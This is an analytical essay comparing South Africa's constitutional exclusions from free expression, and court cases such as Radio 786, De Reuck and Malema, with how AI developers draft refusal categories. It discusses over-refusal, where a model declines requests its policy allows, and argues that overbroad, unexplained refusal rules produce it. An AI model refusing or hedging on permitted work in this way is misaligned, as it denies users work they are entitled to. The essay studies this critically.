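# South Africa's constitutional speech exclusions as a template for what AI models decline to produce

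## The South African clause and the AI policy problem

Section 16 of South Africa's 1996 Constitution guarantees freedom of expression and then names three kinds of expression that the guarantee does not cover. Companies that build AI models write policies with a similar purpose, describing the kinds of text or images a model should decline to produce. In both cases, the drafters have to separate a small amount of dangerous expression from a much larger amount that is only unwelcome, using a few phrases that others will apply to cases nobody foresaw.

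### What section 16 contains

Section 16 is in the *Bill of Rights* (1996), the second chapter of the Constitution. Its first subsection gives everyone the right to freedom of expression and names some of what this "includes": a free press and free media generally, sharing and receiving information and ideas, making art, and pursuing scholarship and scientific research. These are only examples, so the right also covers expression that fits none of them.

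Under the second subsection, the right "does not extend to" propaganda for war, incitement of imminent violence, or advocacy of hatred based on race, ethnicity, gender or religion that also "constitutes incitement to cause harm". These are the three kinds of excluded expression. Incitement, which appears in the last two, means expression that tries to get others to do something, rather than describing, defending or predicting it, so a historian who explains why a crowd burned down a shop is not inciting anyone.

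The exclusion for hatred applies only when someone advocates hatred on one of the four listed grounds and in a way that incites harm. Hatred of a political party is not covered, however fierce the language, because party is not a listed ground. A bigoted remark that doesn't urge anyone to do anything also falls outside the exclusion, because it lacks incitement.

Expression outside the three items in section 16(2) remains protected, but Parliament may still restrict it if the restriction passes the limitation test in section 36, which is a proportionality test. This creates three tiers: expression that section 16(2) excludes from protection but does not itself ban, protected expression that a law may justifiably restrict, and protected expression that no law may justifiably restrict.

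### The censorship that came before

This text followed a very different approach to controlling expression. Under apartheid, the system of legal racial separation that ended with the 1994 elections, a permanent state apparatus decided what people could print, sell, import and own. Its main statute for books, pictures, recordings and films was the *Publications Act, 1974*, whose central test was whether a work was "undesirable". A work was undesirable if it, or any part of it, was "offensive or harmful to public morals", blasphemous, or "offensive to the religious convictions or feelings of any section of the inhabitants". The Act also covered anything that brought a section of the inhabitants "into ridicule or contempt" or was "harmful to the relations between any sections of the inhabitants".

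Censors could condemn a whole book for one passage. Section 47(4) also required them to disregard the purpose of the work's maker or distributor, so the law treated a novelist who exposed racial contempt the same as a pamphleteer who spread it. Section 1 required everyone applying the Act to recognise the population's endeavour "to uphold a Christian view of life".

Committees of at least three people, drawn from a list that a minister compiled, decided what was undesirable. Once a decision appeared in the Government Gazette, distributing the work was a crime. A committee could also ban possession of it, subject to confirmation by an appeal board. If a committee found one issue of a periodical undesirable and thought later issues probably would be too, it could declare every future edition undesirable. This was prior restraint in a pure form, because it stopped expression before publication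 instead of holding the speaker responsible afterwards. Nobody could appeal these bodies' decisions to an ordinary court, although the Supreme Court could review the appeal board's decisions.

The Act illustrates two drafting faults, overbreadth and vagueness. An overbroad rule catches acceptable expression along with its proper target, as a ban on ridiculing any section of the population catches most satire. A rule is vague when people cannot tell in advance what it covers. A publisher in 1975 could read "harmful to the relations between any sections" and still not know whether a novel about a mixed marriage would pass.

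### From Article 20 to section 16(2)

The Constitutional Assembly wrote the permanent constitution. It received some two million submissions from the public and civil society groups, according to *Background to the Constitutional Assembly*, and in September 1994 it set up six Theme Committees, each with its own technical experts. Theme Committee 4, which handled fundamental rights, could start from section 15 of the interim Constitution of 1993. That section protected speech and expression without naming any exclusions and left hate speech and war propaganda to a general limitation clause.

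The parties disagreed about whether to keep it that way. The Constitutional Assembly's *Report and Draft Formulation, Freedom of Expression* (1995) records that the African National Congress (ANC), which had won the 1994 election, wanted a special sub-clause allowing restrictions on hate speech. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, and the liberal Democratic Party were content with the general clause. The Freedom Front preferred to leave the matter to ordinary legislation. The African Christian Democratic Party asked for a right to censorship based on biblical values, which would have preserved something of the 1974 Act.

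The committee's experts drew their wording from Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty of 1966. Article 20 requires states to outlaw propaganda for war and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". Marais (2015), in *Does the Constitution call for the criminalisation of hate speech?*, traces the international norms behind Article 20 to the years after the Second World War, when governments had seen extreme hate speech drive mass killing. The provisional South African text of June 1995 nearly copied the article. It stated that propaganda for war "shall be prohibited", and it also prohibited advocacy of racial or religious hatred that amounted to any of the treaty's three kinds of incitement.

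Over the next ten months the drafters altered nearly every part of that copy and dropped the command to prohibit. In the Constitutional Assembly's undated *Refined Working Draft*, the protected expression "does not include" propaganda for war, and by December 1995 the working draft had the phrase "does not extend to". The change matters to anyone who wants to borrow the clause, because a list of what must be banned works differently from a list of what loses protection, even when the items match.

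The Constitutional Assembly's *Draft Report of the Constitutional Committee Subcommittee* (1995) shows that on 9 October 1995 the Democratic Party proposed confining the hatred item to "incitement to imminent violence". The ANC wanted to place imminent violence beside propaganda for war instead, and to make the list of grounds open-ended by inserting the word "including". The final text lists incitement of imminent violence as a separate item, leaves the hatred item wider than the Democratic Party had asked, and limits the grounds to four. It keeps gender, which is absent from Article 20, although the African Christian Democratic Party had reserved its position on it.

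In February 1996 the Assembly's independent advisers examined whether an exclusion was wise. The Panel of Constitutional Experts' *The Constitutional Protection of Freedom of Expression and "Hate Speech"* (1996) confirmed that the draft corresponded "to a considerable degree" with Article 20. It also judged the draft wider than the American rule in *Brandenburg v Ohio* (1969), which lets a state punish advocacy only where the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The panel advised that naming a kind of expression in an exclusion will generally restrict the right more than a general clause would, because a court that finds the expression within the exclusion need not ask whether the law against it is reasonable. But if the drafters worded the exclusion very narrowly, the state could still restrict related expression under the general clause, and the exclusion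 would be more symbolic than practical. The panel left the choice to the politicians.

The last large change to the draft clause came in March 1996. On 5 March the draft before the Constitutional Committee Sub-committee (1996) still used the phrase "incitement to discrimination". By 20 March, in the Constitutional Assembly's *Political Party Discussions on the Bill of Rights* (1996), this had become "incitement to cause harm", in brackets, with a footnote marking the item as still under discussion. The footnote gives no reason for the change, so the drafts offer little help in working out what "harm" was meant to cover. Minutes of the Constitutional Assembly (1996) record that its Constitutional Committee had "fully agreed" the section by 17 April. The Constitution came into force in February 1997.

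### How a written refusal category becomes behaviour

Companies now offer the public AI models that produce text, images or other content on request. Generation is the production of that content, before anyone publishes it. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to generate some or all of what the user asked for. It is usually based on a refusal category, a written description of a kind of output that a model should decline to produce. Developers publish these categories as part of a behaviour specification, a document stating how the model should act. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes and uses its specification, which it first issued in 2024.

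Some rules in these documents are hard rules, which apply in every context, and others are weighing rules, under which the model balances benefit against harm. OpenAI uses the name "hard rules" only for a small set of boundaries that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override. For grey areas, it provides lists of considerations to balance and short worked examples. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI approves the answer that supplies the plan over one that opens with ethical questions about the venture.

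Text of this sort does nothing until somebody builds it into a system, and there are three main ways of doing so.

The first is training. A developer gathers requests from both sides of a category's boundary, has people or another model grade the answers against the written policy, and adjusts the model to make well-graded answers more likely. Some methods also use the policy text in training. Under deliberative alignment, a technique that OpenAI uses, the model learns the rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. Either way, the model learns a tendency to follow the policy, and it can still make mistakes. OpenAI lists several causes: training lags behind revisions of the text, sometimes teaches conduct that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation that real users produce. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then handle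 unfamiliar requests badly. OpenAI therefore runs separate test scenarios to see how far its models depart from the text.

A classifier is a separate model, often a smaller one, that runs alongside the main model and estimates how likely the request, the answer or both are to fall within a category. If the estimate exceeds a threshold the developer chooses, the system blocks the answer or sends the exchange to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more of the targeted material but also stops more harmless requests. The developer has to turn the written category into labelled examples, so any ambiguity in the wording carries over to the classifier.

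A business that builds a product on a model can direct it without new training by placing written instructions before each conversation. The model processes these together with the user's request. A homework service for children might use them to add its own refusal category. Instructions from different sources can conflict, and OpenAI ranks them in what it calls a chain of command. A request for help making a bomb fails because it breaks a hard rule. A user who asks the model for a funny insult about themselves will generally get one, because the user's request outranks the default against abuse.

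### Two rules about groups

Suppose a policy team wants to prohibit a leaflet that calls on residents to drive an ethnic minority out of their town. It could write "no offensive content about groups" or "no advocacy of hatred that incites harm", and either rule would cover the leaflet.

The two rules give different results when a teacher asks for a summary of the racial theories behind apartheid, a comedian asks for jokes about her own church, or a campaigner asks for an essay arguing that a religion treats women cruelly. The first rule covers all three requests because each could offend members of some group. The second covers none of them because nobody is trying to rouse people to harm anyone. The first rule is therefore overbroad. It is also vague, since a user cannot know whose offence counts or how much of it, and it is uncomfortably close to the 1974 Act's headings on "ridicule or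 contempt" and on religious feelings.

OpenAI's drafting standard is that, given a realistic request, one reader should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules. The word "offensive" meets this standard poorly, because two graders with different ideas of offence will mark the same joke differently. A model trained on their marks may well learn to respond to a surface feature instead, such as a slur or the name of a group. Graders can also disagree about "hatred" and "harm", but they can at least check for a call to act.

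The two rules also show why a bad rule and a badly applied rule need different remedies. Over-refusal means declining a request that the policy, properly read, allows. A model that refuses the teacher under the second rule is over-refusing, and better training may fix that. Under the first rule, the same refusal is arguably correct, and the remedy is to rewrite the rule.

But narrow wording can let through requests that a developer may want to decline. The first rule would stop a request for a calm, footnoted essay that argues one race is less intelligent than another but urges nobody to act, while the second, read strictly, would allow it. Marais reads section 16(2)(c) this strictly. On that reading, the section does not cover hurtful or discriminatory views as such, even when the speaker intends to disadvantage the group. It is aimed at the danger that hatred stirred up in an audience will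 lead to cruelty. In South Africa, Parliament could still legislate against the essay if the law passed the limitation test. A developer who copied only the three exclusions would have no such second stage.

The proposal is that a refusal policy should keep its absolute exclusions few and narrowly worded, like the three in the South African clause, and require a stated justification for every other refusal. Whether this is a good pattern depends partly on how well the South African wording has held up in court, and partly on whether wording meant for speakers with audiences still makes sense for a system that drafts text for one person.

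Nobody appears to have proposed section 16(2) in print as a template for what AI models decline to produce. OpenAI compares its specification with a written constitution that needs case law to settle hard cases, but that general analogy does not support the use of this particular clause. The comparison must therefore be judged as an argument about drafting. It does not depend on AI companies having a legal duty to generate whatever the Constitution protects. Under section 8, the Bill of Rights binds the state throughout, but it binds private companies only as far as the nature of the right and of the duty allows.

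## Exclusion is not prohibition: the three tiers

*Freedom of Expression*, Cohen's chapter in a University of Cape Town textbook, describes two steps that South African courts follow in order when someone challenges a law that restricts expression. A court first decides whether the conduct is expression at all, and judges have read that word widely enough to include erotic dancing. It then decides whether section 16(2) excludes the expression. The state has to defend the law under the limitation test only if section 16(2) does not exclude it.

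The Constitutional Court, the country's highest court on constitutional questions, explained this order in 2002, in a case about a community radio station.

### The Radio 786 case

On 8 May 1998 Radio 786, which the Islamic Unity Convention ran under licence, broadcast a programme called "Zionism and Israel: An in-depth analysis". It featured an interview with Yaqub Zaki, a historian and author, who questioned the legitimacy of the state of Israel. He also claimed that Jews in the concentration camps had died of diseases such as typhus, not by gassing, and that only a million had died. Both claims are false and are familiar forms of Holocaust denial.

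The South African Jewish Board of Deputies complained to the Independent Broadcasting Authority, which licensed stations and enforced their code of conduct. Clause 2(a) of the code forbade material that was indecent, offended public morals or religious feelings, or was likely to prejudice the safety of the state, public order or "relations between sections of the population". The Board relied on the last ground. The code was part of a 1993 statute that predated the new constitutional order, and its wording was close to that of the Publications Act of 1974.

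The station went to court to stop the complaint from being heard. A High Court judge ruled for the station on procedural grounds and declined to decide whether the clause was constitutional. The Constitutional Court then took the case directly, partly because the Board was likely to renew its complaint. The judges treated the question as an abstract one about the rule, so what Zaki had said on air was irrelevant to it.

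Langa (2002) wrote for a unanimous court in *Islamic Unity Convention v Independent Broadcasting Authority*. In paragraphs 31 to 36, he started from the words "does not extend to" in section 16(2). He called the section "definitional" because it fixes the boundary of the right. Parliament may therefore prohibit anything the section lists without limiting the right to free expression. If the state regulates expression beyond that list, it "encroaches on the terrain of protected expression" and has to meet section 36.

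He then compared the broadcasting ban with the list. The ban did not require hatred, any of the four listed grounds, or any potential to cause harm. Propaganda for war or advocacy of racial hatred may well damage relations between groups, but so can much other expression, such as an accurate news report about who owns the farmland in a district. The ban limited the right because it covered so much expression that section 16(2) leaves protected.

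The Board tried to save the ban by reading it narrowly. It took "likely to prejudice" to mean "probably cause material damage", and "sections" to mean groups identified by race, ethnicity, gender or religion. A broadcast would have to lead other groups to despise, hate or harm the group it targeted, and that group would have to blame another section of society as a whole. South African courts prefer an interpretation that keeps a law within the Constitution, as long as it does not strain the words. Langa found the Board's interpretation unduly strained. The words also had to be clear enough for the regulator to handle complaints consistently.

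Policy teams at AI companies can end up in the Board's position by keeping a broad phrase such as "divisive content" in a refusal category and relying on graders to understand that it means something much narrower. Only the people who were at the meeting would then know the narrower meaning.

### The five factors, applied to the broadcasting ban

Section 36 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa* (1996) permits a restriction only through a law of general application, which means a rule laid down for everyone, as opposed to an official's decision about one speaker. The restriction must also be reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society based on dignity, equality and freedom. Judges weigh everything relevant, and the section names five factors:

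- the nature of the right
- how important the purpose of the restriction is
- what kind of restriction it is and how far it goes
- how the restriction relates to its purpose
- whether less restrictive means could achieve the purpose

Langa did not go through these five in order, but his reasoning in paragraphs 44 to 51, together with his earlier discussion of the right, covers them all.

He stressed that free expression is a right of listeners as well as speakers, and he treated it as central to democracy but not superior to the right to dignity. He accepted that the ban had an important purpose, because law and custom had divided South Africans for centuries and advocating hatred of people for characteristics they cannot change helps sustain discrimination.

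The ban failed mainly because it was absolute and so wide that a broadcaster could hardly know beforehand what it covered. The Board replied that the practical effect was small, since the code applied only to licensed broadcasters, carried no criminal penalty, and let a broadcaster opt out by joining a body with another approved code. Langa rejected all three points. A rule that binds only broadcasters still limits what their audiences can hear. The regulator could suspend a repeat offender's licence for up to 30 days, a serious penalty for a business that does nothing but broadcast. Being able to opt out of an unconstitutional law does not make it valid.

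The ban also fit its purpose poorly. The code's preamble based broadcasters' freedom on each person's right to receive and share opinions, which the ban inhibited. By March 1999 the Authority had itself concluded that the clause was too broad and had sent the minister narrower, less restrictive proposals. Langa saw no sign that they would work less well.

Neither the Authority nor the minister offered any justification for the ban, so only the organisation that had complained defended it. The case is therefore good evidence of how the test works, but weaker evidence of how strictly the Court would treat a broad rule that a government defended with facts.

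The Court declared the ban invalid except where it covered the three kinds of excluded expression. Langa thought striking it out entirely would leave "a dangerous gap" in an area the Constitution requires the state to regulate. The legislature could leave regulation at that minimum or go further, subject to section 36. The Court expressed no view on whether Zaki's interview amounted to advocacy of hatred that incites harm, leaving that to the complaints committee. The Court used the same sequence in 2021, in *Qwelane v South African Human Rights Commission*, to test a statutory definition of hate speech.

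Section 36 tests laws rather than individual remarks, so nobody can draw up a permanent list of expression that the state may never restrict. Whether a law may restrict protected expression depends on what the state proposes to do. Cohen's account of *Print Media South Africa v Minister of Home Affairs* (2012) gives an example. A statute required publishers to submit material containing "sexual conduct" to a government board before publication. The Constitutional Court accepted the aim of protecting children but struck down the requirement because the state had milder means, such as forbidding anyone to distribute pornography to children or asking a judge to stop a particular publication. A law could therefore set an age limit for a magazine even if it could not subject that magazine to prior restraint by officials. The Court also held that any regulation of protected expression, including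 mere classification, limits the right.

### A list that bans nothing

Section 16(2) contains no command to the public, so nobody can break it. A person who publishes propaganda for war loses the protection of section 16, but the state cannot punish that person without some other rule, such as a statute. Parliament may ban such propaganda completely, ban it in part or leave it alone. After the judgment in the Radio 786 case, the rule that still bound broadcasters was the old clause 2(a), which the court had narrowed.

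Article 20 of the ICCPR, by contrast, requires states to ban what it lists. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, called on states in *General Comment 11* (1983) to attach an appropriate sanction as well. Its *General Comment 34* (2011) added that each ban must also satisfy the treaty's ordinary test for restrictions on expression, in Article 19.

The treaty requires a state to ban the listed expression and to justify the ban. Section 16(2) of South Africa's constitution does not require a ban, and if the state imposes one, it need not justify it as a limit on free expression. Any duty South Africa has to outlaw this expression comes from the treaty.

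Parliament itself has confused exclusion with prohibition. Amendments in force since March 2022 added a definition of "hate speech" to the *Films and Publications Act* (1996). The definition refers to speech "which is prohibited in terms of section 16 (2)" of the Constitution, although section 16(2) prohibits nothing. It is the Act's own section 18H, restated in the Government Gazette (2024), that forbids anyone to distribute a film, game or publication that falls within versions of the three exclusions. Under section 24G, a person who does so knowingly faces a fine of up to R150,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

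The Act is also wider than the constitutional list. Its ban on advocating hatred covers seventeen characteristics, including age, disability, language, nationality and sexual orientation, while section 16(2)(c) lists only four. Advocating hatred of a religious group in a way that incites harm would fall within the exclusion. If the same speech targeted foreigners as such, or the elderly, prosecuting it would restrict protected expression, and the state would have to justify that part of the offence under section 36. It might well succeed, since hatred of foreigners can get people killed just as hatred of a religion can.

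A regulator can also ban less than the clause permits. ICASA, which succeeded the Independent Broadcasting Authority, forbids licensees to broadcast the three kinds of excluded expression. But its *Regulations Regarding the Code of Conduct for Broadcasting Service Licensees* (2009) exempt genuine scientific, documentary, dramatic, artistic and religious broadcasts, and genuine discussion of matters of public interest. Some of this exempt material would probably not be incitement anyway, but the exemption spares a documentary maker from having to prove that. ICASA did not have to justify the exemption constitutionally. The regulations also ban material that "sanctions, promotes or glamorises violence", which goes well beyond section 16(2) and so needs justification.

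Section 16(2) removes the protection of only one right, so other rights still limit how the state may restrict the listed kinds of speech. A law that punished only war propaganda written in Zulu would not limit any right under section 16, but it would still face a challenge under the equality clause, which lists language as a ground of unfair discrimination.

### Absent from the list and still a crime

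Section 16(2) does not mention child sexual abuse material, which South African statute calls child pornography. That omission would be alarming if the section listed everything the state may forbid. The Constitutional Court dealt with this a year after the Radio 786 case, in *De Reuck v Director of Public Prosecutions (Witwatersrand Local Division) and Others* (Langa, 2003).

Prosecutors charged Tasco de Reuck, a film producer, with possessing and importing child pornography under an earlier version of the Films and Publications Act. The Act's definition of the term covered any image, "real or simulated, however created", of a person who was or appeared to be under 18 in specified kinds of sexual conduct or display. De Reuck argued that the offence was vague and overbroad, and that it violated his rights to equality, privacy and free expression.

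The state argued that the images were not expression at all, because they served none of the values behind free speech. It did not claim that section 16(2) excluded them. It also pointed to American law, which places certain categories outside constitutional protection. Langa rejected the argument, writing that South African courts deal with limits on rights under section 36 and "not at the threshold level". Judges may not add to the exclusions whenever they find material vile. He also disagreed with the High Court's view that people who possess such images forfeit their rights to expression and privacy altogether.

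The ban then passed the limitation test. The expression had little value and was peripheral to the right. Langa weighed it against three purposes of the ban: protecting the dignity of children, destroying the market for photographs made by abusing them, and preventing people from using the images to harm other children. The first and third purposes applied even to an image of an imaginary child, although he acknowledged that making such an image physically injures no child.

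A police superintendent described South African cases in which abusers had shown images to children to prepare them for abuse. The state had no empirical support for two other claims, that the images strengthen a belief that sex with children is acceptable and that they feed fantasies before an attack. Langa accepted these on common sense, noting that researchers might find it unethical to test them. A justification under section 36 therefore does not always require empirical research.

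De Reuck proposed a milder rule that would give film-makers and researchers a defence if they had a legitimate purpose. Langa thought people would use the defence as a cover, and that prosecutors would struggle to disprove false claims. He considered the risk across everyone who might possess the images, rather than person by person, because some of them would use the images to harm children. The Act already let someone with a genuine purpose apply to the film board for an exemption, argue their case with a lawyer's help, and ask a court to review a refusal. With that safeguard in place, the Court upheld the offence and dismissed the appeal.

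The outcome was an outright criminal ban on something the Constitution protects in principle. "Protected" means only that the state must give adequate reasons before it interferes, so protected expression can still be unlawful or bad. Excluded expression is also not necessarily worse than protected expression, since few people would consider a war poster worse than images of child abuse.

### The three tiers as a refusal policy

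Carried over to AI, the structure rests on three premises, and they are not equally secure.

The first premise is that a developer may decline to generate excluded expression without further argument. In South Africa, an elected assembly already weighed free expression against these particular dangers and put the result in the constitution, so a court need not repeat the exercise. A developer has no such mandate, so it can adopt the list only because the items are narrow and their dangers plain. This makes the premise most persuasive for the clearest cases, such as a request for a leaflet urging a crowd to burn down a mosque tonight.

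The premise permits refusal but does not require it. Suppose a history teacher wants a piece of war propaganda in the style of 1914 for pupils to analyse. The clause doesn't settle whether a model should write it, so someone has to decide. A developer that understood this could write an exception for teaching, drama and documentary work, much as ICASA did for broadcasters, whereas one that treated the South African list as a set of bans would instruct its model to refuse.

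The equality point also applies to AI models. A model that declines to write incitement against one religion but writes it against another treats users and targets unequally, even if the developer could properly have refused both.

Under the second premise, every other refusal needs a stated reason and a response in proportion to it. This covers most of what a cautious developer would want to refuse. Bomb-making instructions don't urge anyone to act, so they are not incitement, and nothing else on the South African list covers them. A developer that copied only section 16(2) would have to provide them. The approach in *De Reuck* works better. The developer states the danger, describes the category narrowly, and considers whether a general account of the chemistry would meet most legitimate needs. It may then conclude that an exception for users who claim a good purpose would fail, because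 the model cannot check the claim and a few of the people sending the same request mean to kill. That reasoning ends in a hard rule, even though the category is not on the list of exclusions.

Langa also counted the exemption procedure in favour of the strict offence. Similarly, a developer can better justify refusing working malware to everyone if security researchers can apply for access and learn why an application failed.

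The five factors become questions for whoever drafts the category. How much is the answer worth to the people who usually ask? How serious is the harm? Would the model decline a whole subject or only one form of help? Would refusing reduce the harm, or is the same material already widely available? Would a partial answer be enough? *Johncom Media Investments v M*, another case in Cohen's chapter, illustrates the last question. A statute barred the press from publishing almost everything that emerged in divorce proceedings. The Constitutional Court found that withholding the names would protect the children while letting the press report the rest. By the same logic, a model asked for an account of a real custody dispute can write it without identifying the child.

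The calm, footnoted essay on race and intelligence, which falls outside the exclusion for hatred, is a harder case. A developer might reason that polished versions of the argument, produced on demand and in bulk, would harm the people they describe, but that refusing to discuss the subject would fail a student who has to rebut the argument. It would then be proportionate for the model to explain the claims, their history and the evidence against them, but decline to write the one-sided essay. Another developer might think the essay is so easy to get elsewhere that refusing would achieve nothing, and let the model write it. The test doesn't settle this disagreement, but under it each developer must state which factual claim its policy depends on.

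The drafter should run this test when writing the category, rather than have the model run it afresh for every request. The Constitutional Court likewise set aside the content of Zaki's interview and examined the rule. In *De Reuck*, Langa linked the requirement of a law of general application to the principle that rules must be clear and accessible. By the same standard, a refusal that rests on no published category would fail before anyone weighed its merits, and so would a category whose meaning only the graders know. The drafter may still conclude from the test that the model should weigh certain things in each conversation, but the instruction to weigh them and the list of things to weigh would then be the published rule.

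Under the third premise, the model answers a request if the developer can find no adequate reason to refuse it. The fact that an answer would offend someone is not an adequate reason. In the Radio 786 case, Langa adopted the European Court of Human Rights' principle that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". This tier includes much political satire, blasphemy and bad-tempered argument, as well as many requests that only look alarming, such as a question about how a historical massacre was organised.

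Under *Print Media*, even classification limits the right, so a developer should not assume that responses short of refusal need no justification. An answer that comes with a lecture, or that the model has quietly made vaguer, also gives the user less than they asked for. It should have a reason, though a weaker one than refusal requires. OpenAI's preference for supplying the tobacco company's business plan without raising questions about ethics fits this approach.

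### Whether a developer owes anyone a reason

All this assumes that a developer should have to justify its model's refusals, which a developer may deny. Unlike a parliament, a company that sells a writing tool can't imprison people for what they write. If its model declines an essay, the user can write it themselves or try a competitor. Newspapers turn down articles every day without giving reasons, and a company may also have its own views about what its product should write. Section 8 of the Constitution leaves some room for duties on private companies, but we can suppose that it imposes none here.

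The Board of Deputies made similar points about the broadcasting ban, and Langa rejected them, but not all his replies work against an AI developer. He answered the opt-out argument by saying that an unconstitutional law is invalid even for people who can avoid it. A company's policy is not a law, so a user's freedom to go elsewhere does count in the developer's favour, though less so where the few leading models all refuse the same thing. His point about audiences applies better to developers. Listeners lose something when a broadcaster stays silent, and so do would-be users when a widely used model refuses a category of request. That gives a developer a reason to take care, though not yet a duty to explain itself.

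Even if a developer has no duty to give reasons for its rules, a rule without them is hard to apply correctly. Suppose a rule says a model should not state the doses of medicines, and a nurse asks for the usual dose of a common painkiller for a child of a given weight. If the developer wrote the rule to keep people from planning an overdose, the model can answer her. If it wrote the rule because the model used to get the arithmetic wrong, the model should send her to a formulary, and the developer should drop the rule once the errors stop. Without a stated reason, the model refuses in both cases, and nobody reading the rule can tell whether that is correct or an over-refusal. A behaviour specification should include reasons because graders, and models trained on the text, will use them to decide cases the drafters did not foresee.

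Commercial motives complicate the proportionality test. A developer may decline to produce erotica because it does not want to be in that business, and users are better off being told so than being given a pretence about harm. But almost any refusal is proportionate to a wish not to do something, so the test would rule out little. South African judges avoid this difficulty because section 36 tells them in advance to judge a limitation by the standard of a society based on dignity, equality and freedom. A developer would have to choose and publish its own standard before "importance of the purpose" meant much.

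A developer would also need to give someone outside the drafting team the power to remove a refusal category. In the Radio 786 case, the officials responsible for the ban offered no justification, and the Court struck down the parts that went beyond the three exclusions. Without an outsider who has that power, a developer that offers no justification keeps its refusal category.

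## Incitement of imminent violence and propaganda for war

The Constitution does not define any of the terms in section 16(2)(a) and (b). Judges have said most about incitement, which was a crime in South Africa long before 1996. They have said much less about imminence and very little about propaganda for war.

### What counts as inciting

The Appellate Division, once the country's highest court of appeal, described an inciter as someone who "reaches and seeks to influence the mind of another" towards committing a crime. Justice Majiedt collected this and other older rulings in a 2020 dissent, which Politicsweb's *Riotous Assembly Act* (2020) reproduces with the majority judgment. Under those rulings, nobody can incite by staying silent. The words must reach the intended listener, and the speaker must intend to influence that listener to commit the crime. The listener does not have to obey,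 so someone who tries to hire a killer and is turned down has still incited murder.

Prosecutors must prove the intention beyond reasonable doubt, which can be hard even when the language is strong. In one apartheid-era case that Majiedt cited, Nathie had presented a report at a meeting, calling on the Indian community to defy a law on racially separate residential areas. The appeal judges read the report as a forceful call to unite and protest, and held that the state had not proved a call to break the law.

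Section 17 of the Riotous Assemblies Act of 1956 creates another offence, which depends more on likely results than on intention. People incite public violence if they speak or publish words that would, in the circumstances, naturally and probably lead to it. In *Debate on Draft Resolution of Apartheid Legislation*, justice minister Michael Masutha defended keeping the section despite its apartheid origins, because he thought repealing it without a replacement would leave the state unable to respond to lawless campaigns.

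The Constitution doesn't specify which approach section 16(2)(b) follows. In the 2020 case, Chief Justice Mogoeng described the exclusions as covering words "meant to cause" war, imminent violence or certain kinds of harm. This wording suggests the speaker's purpose matters, although he was not deciding the point.

### What "imminent" and "violence" add

The word "imminent" limits the exclusion to violence that is about to happen. The usual reason for such a limit is that when violence is weeks away, opponents have time to answer the speaker, listeners to reconsider, and the police to prepare. None of this helps much when the speaker is addressing a crowd already carrying petrol bombs.

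The clause does not define "imminent". The United States Supreme Court considered the same word in *Hess v Indiana* (1973). Police were clearing anti-war demonstrators from a street when Gregory Hess said loudly that they would take the street later. The Court overturned his conviction because, at worst, he had urged people to break the law at some indefinite future time. South African judges may consider foreign rulings but don't have to follow them.

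The clause also leaves open whether "violence" includes damage to property. In ordinary speech it usually includes forceful damage, such as burning down an empty shop, and South Africa's common-law crime of public violence can also cover attacks on property. But expression that falls within the exclusion loses all protection under section 16, which is a reason to read the word narrowly. Under a narrow reading, Parliament could still punish incitement to arson through a law that passes the limitation test. Anyone borrowing the clause for a refusal category should therefore state whether it covers damage to property.

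Some unlawful acts, such as putting up a shack on someone else's empty field, are not violent on either reading. Urging people to do this led to the Constitutional Court's main judgment on incitement.

### Malema and the land

Julius Malema leads the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a left-wing party that wants the state to take land without compensation because, the party argues, colonial settlers took it from Africans by force. Prosecutors charged him over three statements.

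On 16 December 2014, he reportedly told a party conference that he could not occupy all of South Africa's land by himself, so members had to help occupy it everywhere. On 26 June 2016, in Newcastle, KwaZulu-Natal, he allegedly told listeners that if they saw a piece of land they liked, they should occupy it without apologising, because it belonged to them. He appeared in court over that statement on 7 November 2016. Afterwards he again told people to occupy land, since the state had failed to give it to them. He said he was not scared of prison and that the land would be taken "by whatever means necessary".

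Prosecutors brought the charge of inciting others to trespass under section 18(2)(b) of the Riotous Assemblies Act, which the apartheid government passed during a period of mass defiance of its laws. The section made it a crime to incite another person to commit "any offence", and a convicted inciter could receive the same punishment as the person who committed the offence. GroundUp's *Apartheid-era crime of incitement declared unconstitutional* illustrates the section's breadth with the example of someone who encourages people not to pay e-tolls, the electronic charges on some of the country's motorways.

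Malema and the EFF challenged the section. The High Court accepted the offence but struck down the punishment, because it thought judges had to sentence the inciter as heavily as the offender. The Constitutional Court disagreed about the punishment, because "liable" to a sentence means that a court may impose it, and a judge can still give the inciter less. The court then had to decide whether the offence itself was constitutional.

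Seven of the ten judges found the ban on inciting any offence unconstitutional. Mogoeng, writing for them, took the questions in the same order as the Radio 786 case. Inciting someone to commit just any offence is "ordinarily protected" expression, so the state had to justify the ban under the limitation test. The state's justification was crime prevention, which Mogoeng accepted was important but thought too general, since every criminal law has that aim. To justify restricting speech, the state had to show that it was targeting incitement to something that threatened serious harm.

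The apartheid state had punished people for urging others to break laws now widely accepted as unjust, which strengthened Mogoeng's argument. He thought citizens should be free to encourage others, without forcing them, to defy a law they believe is wrong, because the listeners can decide for themselves. A ban limited to inciting serious offences would allow this and still prevent the crimes that matter most. The Court therefore inserted "serious" before "offence" and gave Parliament 24 months to write a better provision.

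Mogoeng listed murder, rape, armed robbery, fraud, human trafficking and corruption as obviously serious offences, and referred judges to lists in the Criminal Procedure Act for further guidance. He admitted that people disagree about what is serious, and that the Court lacked the time and resources to develop a clearer standard. He did not say whether trespass qualified, so although Malema had won the argument about free expression, he could not tell from the judgment whether telling people to occupy land was a crime.

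### The case for leaving the offence alone

Majiedt wrote for the three judges who would have kept the offence as it was. They agreed that it limited free expression but considered the limit small and at the edge of the right. South Africans could argue about land as fiercely as they liked, so long as they didn't urge one another to commit crimes.

He relied on existing safeguards. The state had to prove intention beyond reasonable doubt. Courts disregard trivial breaches, and overworked prosecutors could be expected to do the same. An accused person could raise defences such as necessity, and could never receive more than the maximum sentence for the offence they had incited. He knew of no reported case of the state abusing the section since the start of democracy.

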